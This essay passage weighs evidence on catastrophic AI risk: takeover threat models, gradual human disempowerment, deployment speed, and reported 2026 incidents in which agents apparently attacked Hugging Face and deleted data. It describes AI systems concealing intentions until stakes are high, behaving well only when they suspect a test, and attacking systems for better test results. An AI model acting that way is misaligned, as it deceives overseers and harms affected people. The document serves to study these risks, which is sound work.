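One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that two settings can differ and still be alike in the respects that matter. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. So they have to show that what is new about the fatal setting would change how the AI behaves, not just that the setting is new.

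An AI able to take over has an incentive that weaker systems lack, but this incentive matters only if the AI has goals that a takeover would serve. Similarly, a treasurer who behaves well under audit may be honest or may be waiting for the auditors to leave before stealing. The disagreement is largely about whether low-stakes tests can distinguish AIs that have such goals from those that don't.

Another reply is that AI systems gain power in stages. Bob would be an intern first, then a manager, then a mayor. At every stage he would have to hide his intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Suppose an agent wrongly believes it can get away with something once in every 1,000 opportunities. The chance that it never gives itself away in 10,000 opportunities is about one in 22,000. If it makes this mistake once in a million opportunities, the chance rises to 99%. But a popular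 model might have ten billion opportunities across all its users, and at that rate it would give itself away about 10,000 times.

That arithmetic makes perfect concealment look unlikely, though someone would also have to recognise a slip as one. Even if people noticed and corrected thousands of slips, they would still have to run an AI that could take over to learn whether the corrections had worked on it. The replies lower the chance that this final test goes wrong, perhaps by a great deal, but people still couldn't repeat the test if it did.

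### Losing control in small steps

Irreversible harm might happen without a decisive moment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over their future through many steps, none of which is dangerous by itself.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century. Governments rely on taxes from their citizens' work and on soldiers and police who can refuse an order. If AI did most of this work, that dependence would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which need their citizens' taxes less and can more easily ignore their wishes.

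The harm could grow without anyone acting recklessly, even if every agent did exactly what its user asked. A company might replace a team with AI because its competitors had already done so, and a ministry might let AI draft a law because AI wrote good drafts. In the earlier formula, p would still be zero, because the formula covers only unintended actions.

The process would be hard to reverse because people would need the influence they had lost in order to reverse it. If they handed over 3% of their remaining decisions every year, and needed to hold at least half of all decisions to take any back, they would lose that ability in the 23rd year, with no event to mark it. Each step might look reversible even though the whole process is not, as when an agent deletes a file and then its backup.

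Kulveit and colleagues also explain how a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people might live well, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Rapid economic growth could hide this change for a long time.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because mass unemployment could make AI companies lose customers and political support, which might slow the process before it became permanent.

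Narayanan and Kapoor take slow, accumulating harms seriously but think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it, which would keep people necessary. But they write that when a person has to approve every decision, the person tends to end up approving without really checking, or a less safe competitor wins. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that audits and automatic monitoring cost less than constant approval, and that regulation can impose the same costs on every competitor.

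Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring some of this by tracking AI's share of GDP, its share of major corporate decisions, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. The argument would look much weaker if these figures rose steeply while governments stayed as responsive to voters as before. It would look much stronger if voters repeatedly tried to take decisions back from AI and failed, though by then the evidence might be of little use.

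### Does deployment wait for proof?

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that it faces strict speed limits. *AI is not normal technology* makes the narrower objection that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI will keep following the pattern of earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound. A slow start is some evidence that later effects will also be gradual, but it is weak evidence if the technology itself is changing quickly.

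Current uses of agents give some support to both sides. Medical tools mostly leave prescriptions to doctors, and robotaxis have spread city by city, but payment tools have multiplied quickly.

Even careful industries can deploy a system before its faults appear. Narayanan and Kapoor describe Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help predict the illness beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models. It also shows that a system can pass its tests and then fail with patients, without any deception.

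The stakes can also rise without anyone deciding to raise them. The founder of PocketOS didn't know that one of the company's tokens could delete data, and the UK AI Security Institute was slow to see that internet access had become more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor write about people granting a system access to consequential decisions, which suggests that someone weighs the risk first, but an institution that doesn't know it is raising the stakes can't insist on proof beforehand.

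A company that updates its agent every few months has a long record only for models it no longer uses. That record is still useful if the new model behaves similarly. But in the tests that followed the July 2026 incidents, rates of attack differed widely between successive models, and the newer model sometimes attacked more often.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if banks, hospitals and power companies kept requiring long trials in lower-stakes jobs, including new trials after each major change of model, and would lose support if these institutions began giving new models unsupervised control within months of release. Narayanan and Kapoor call the speed of adoption a key measure to watch, and accept that regulators might act too late if adoption became very fast.

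### Would a capable system wait?

The July attacks on Hugging Face and on an open-source project are evidence that misaligned agents don't always wait for high stakes before misbehaving, because the agents had little to gain beyond a better result on a test.

An agent that waited for high stakes before misbehaving would look the same at low stakes as an aligned agent. Newer models do better on tests, but some of them often suspect they are being tested, so the better results could reflect either better alignment or good behavior only when a model suspects a test.

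Good behaviour can also fail to carry over to new conditions when an agent isn't hiding anything. In Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline but escalated much further in games with one. Someone who had seen only the games without a deadline would have overestimated its restraint, although nothing suggests that the model was waiting for a chance to escalate.

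Some sceptics have described results that would at least shift their expectations. One is for today's agents to almost never fail in ways that companies say they can control, such as deleting whole codebases or lying in their written reasoning. Another is a full explanation of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. If researchers can't fully explain how it works, they will struggle to read the intentions of a much larger model. Other sceptics distrust the first criterion because a developer that aims for zero failures may train an agent to fail less visibly.

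In a fairer test, researchers would measure an agent's failures at several levels of real responsibility and publish a forecast for the next level before raising the stakes. Accurate forecasts across many models would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if agents with clean records suddenly failed when a new option became available, or if researchers discovered, perhaps from a model's internals, that it had been concealing something throughout its tests. Even a long run of accurate forecasts would leave the final increase in stakes untested, but it would be better evidence than anyone has now.

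### Do visible failures lead to correction?

A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in US share prices in which automated trading seems to have played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including automatic pauses in trading, but these did not prevent Knight Capital's losses two years later. Railway's fix after the PocketOS deletion was similarly narrow.

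OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face incident in July. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of trouble two months earlier, and that OpenAI has acknowledged it should have responded faster to some early signs. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces a summary of a New York Times investigation. According to the summary, two employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

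The attack got much more attention. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general, and separate inquiries in California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. The early signs had caused almost no harm, and OpenAI did too little about them. Outsiders acted once another company had been harmed. So low-stakes failures may give plenty of warning and still not lead to correction until one of them causes serious harm.

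After a failure, people can also correct the wrong thing. Nguyen and colleagues argue that calling agents "rogue" draws investigators' attention to the model's behaviour and away from the environment the company designed and the choices its managers made. That could give the company a defence. It could also leave the conditions for the next failure in place, since a better-behaved model would still be running in a poorly monitored test.

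Developers face a similar temptation when they train a model. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of its tasks, and people notice half of these cases. The developer trains it until the visible failures fall by 95%, but the hidden ones stay as they were. The total rate of misbehaviour then falls only from 1% to 0.525%. The agent looks safe enough for a more important job, but almost all its remaining failures go unnoticed.

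Aviation, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as an industry that kept its standards when it adopted AI, has also been slow to act on a visible failure. The US regulator let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after one crashed, and a second crashed less than five months later.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that correction is easier in some fields than in others. After a car crash, investigators can usually trace the harm to a product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still disagree about how much harm the recommendation software does, and regulators have been slow. The losses that Kulveit and colleagues fear would be more like those from social media. The most useful evidence would be how long companies take to get from the first sign of a fault to a fix, and whether the same fault then returns. Nobody can measure either while companies choose which early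 signs to disclose.

### How severe experts think the harm could be

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The last column below shows where actual losses fall on that scale. The two Knight Capital losses and the Boeing loss involved ordinary software, not AI agents.

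| Level | Harm to people | Financial loss | A loss of about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | A $200 restaurant fee |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Lobstar Wilde's tokens |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Knight Capital's accident in 2011 |
| Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Knight Capital in 2012; the Boeing 737 MAX crashes |
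| Catastrophic | Over a million deaths | $100 billion or more | None |

On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 17% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 9% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. For a catastrophe costing $100 billion, the lowest sum that qualifies, the precautions would reduce the expected loss by about $8 billion.

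There are good reasons to think these figures are too high. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no proven record as forecasters. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and the 125 of 272 who rated misalignment may be the ones who worry about it most. Even with precautions, the experts as a group gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including AI that works less well for some groups than for others. That suggests some of them were reluctant to give very low numbers. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse kind of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

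The experts' written reasons reflect the wider disagreement. One expected many narrow agents to do a lot of moderate damage, with less risk of a single disaster. Another thought that misalignment could well go undetected during the first critical period, which would make a catastrophe quite likely. A third wrote that a coding agent that deletes part of a live database might cost a small company thousands of dollars, then imagined the same mistake in a government database of airline passengers.

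Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record. The last round closed in November 2025, eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. Asking the same experts the same questions again would show whether they took the attack as a warning.
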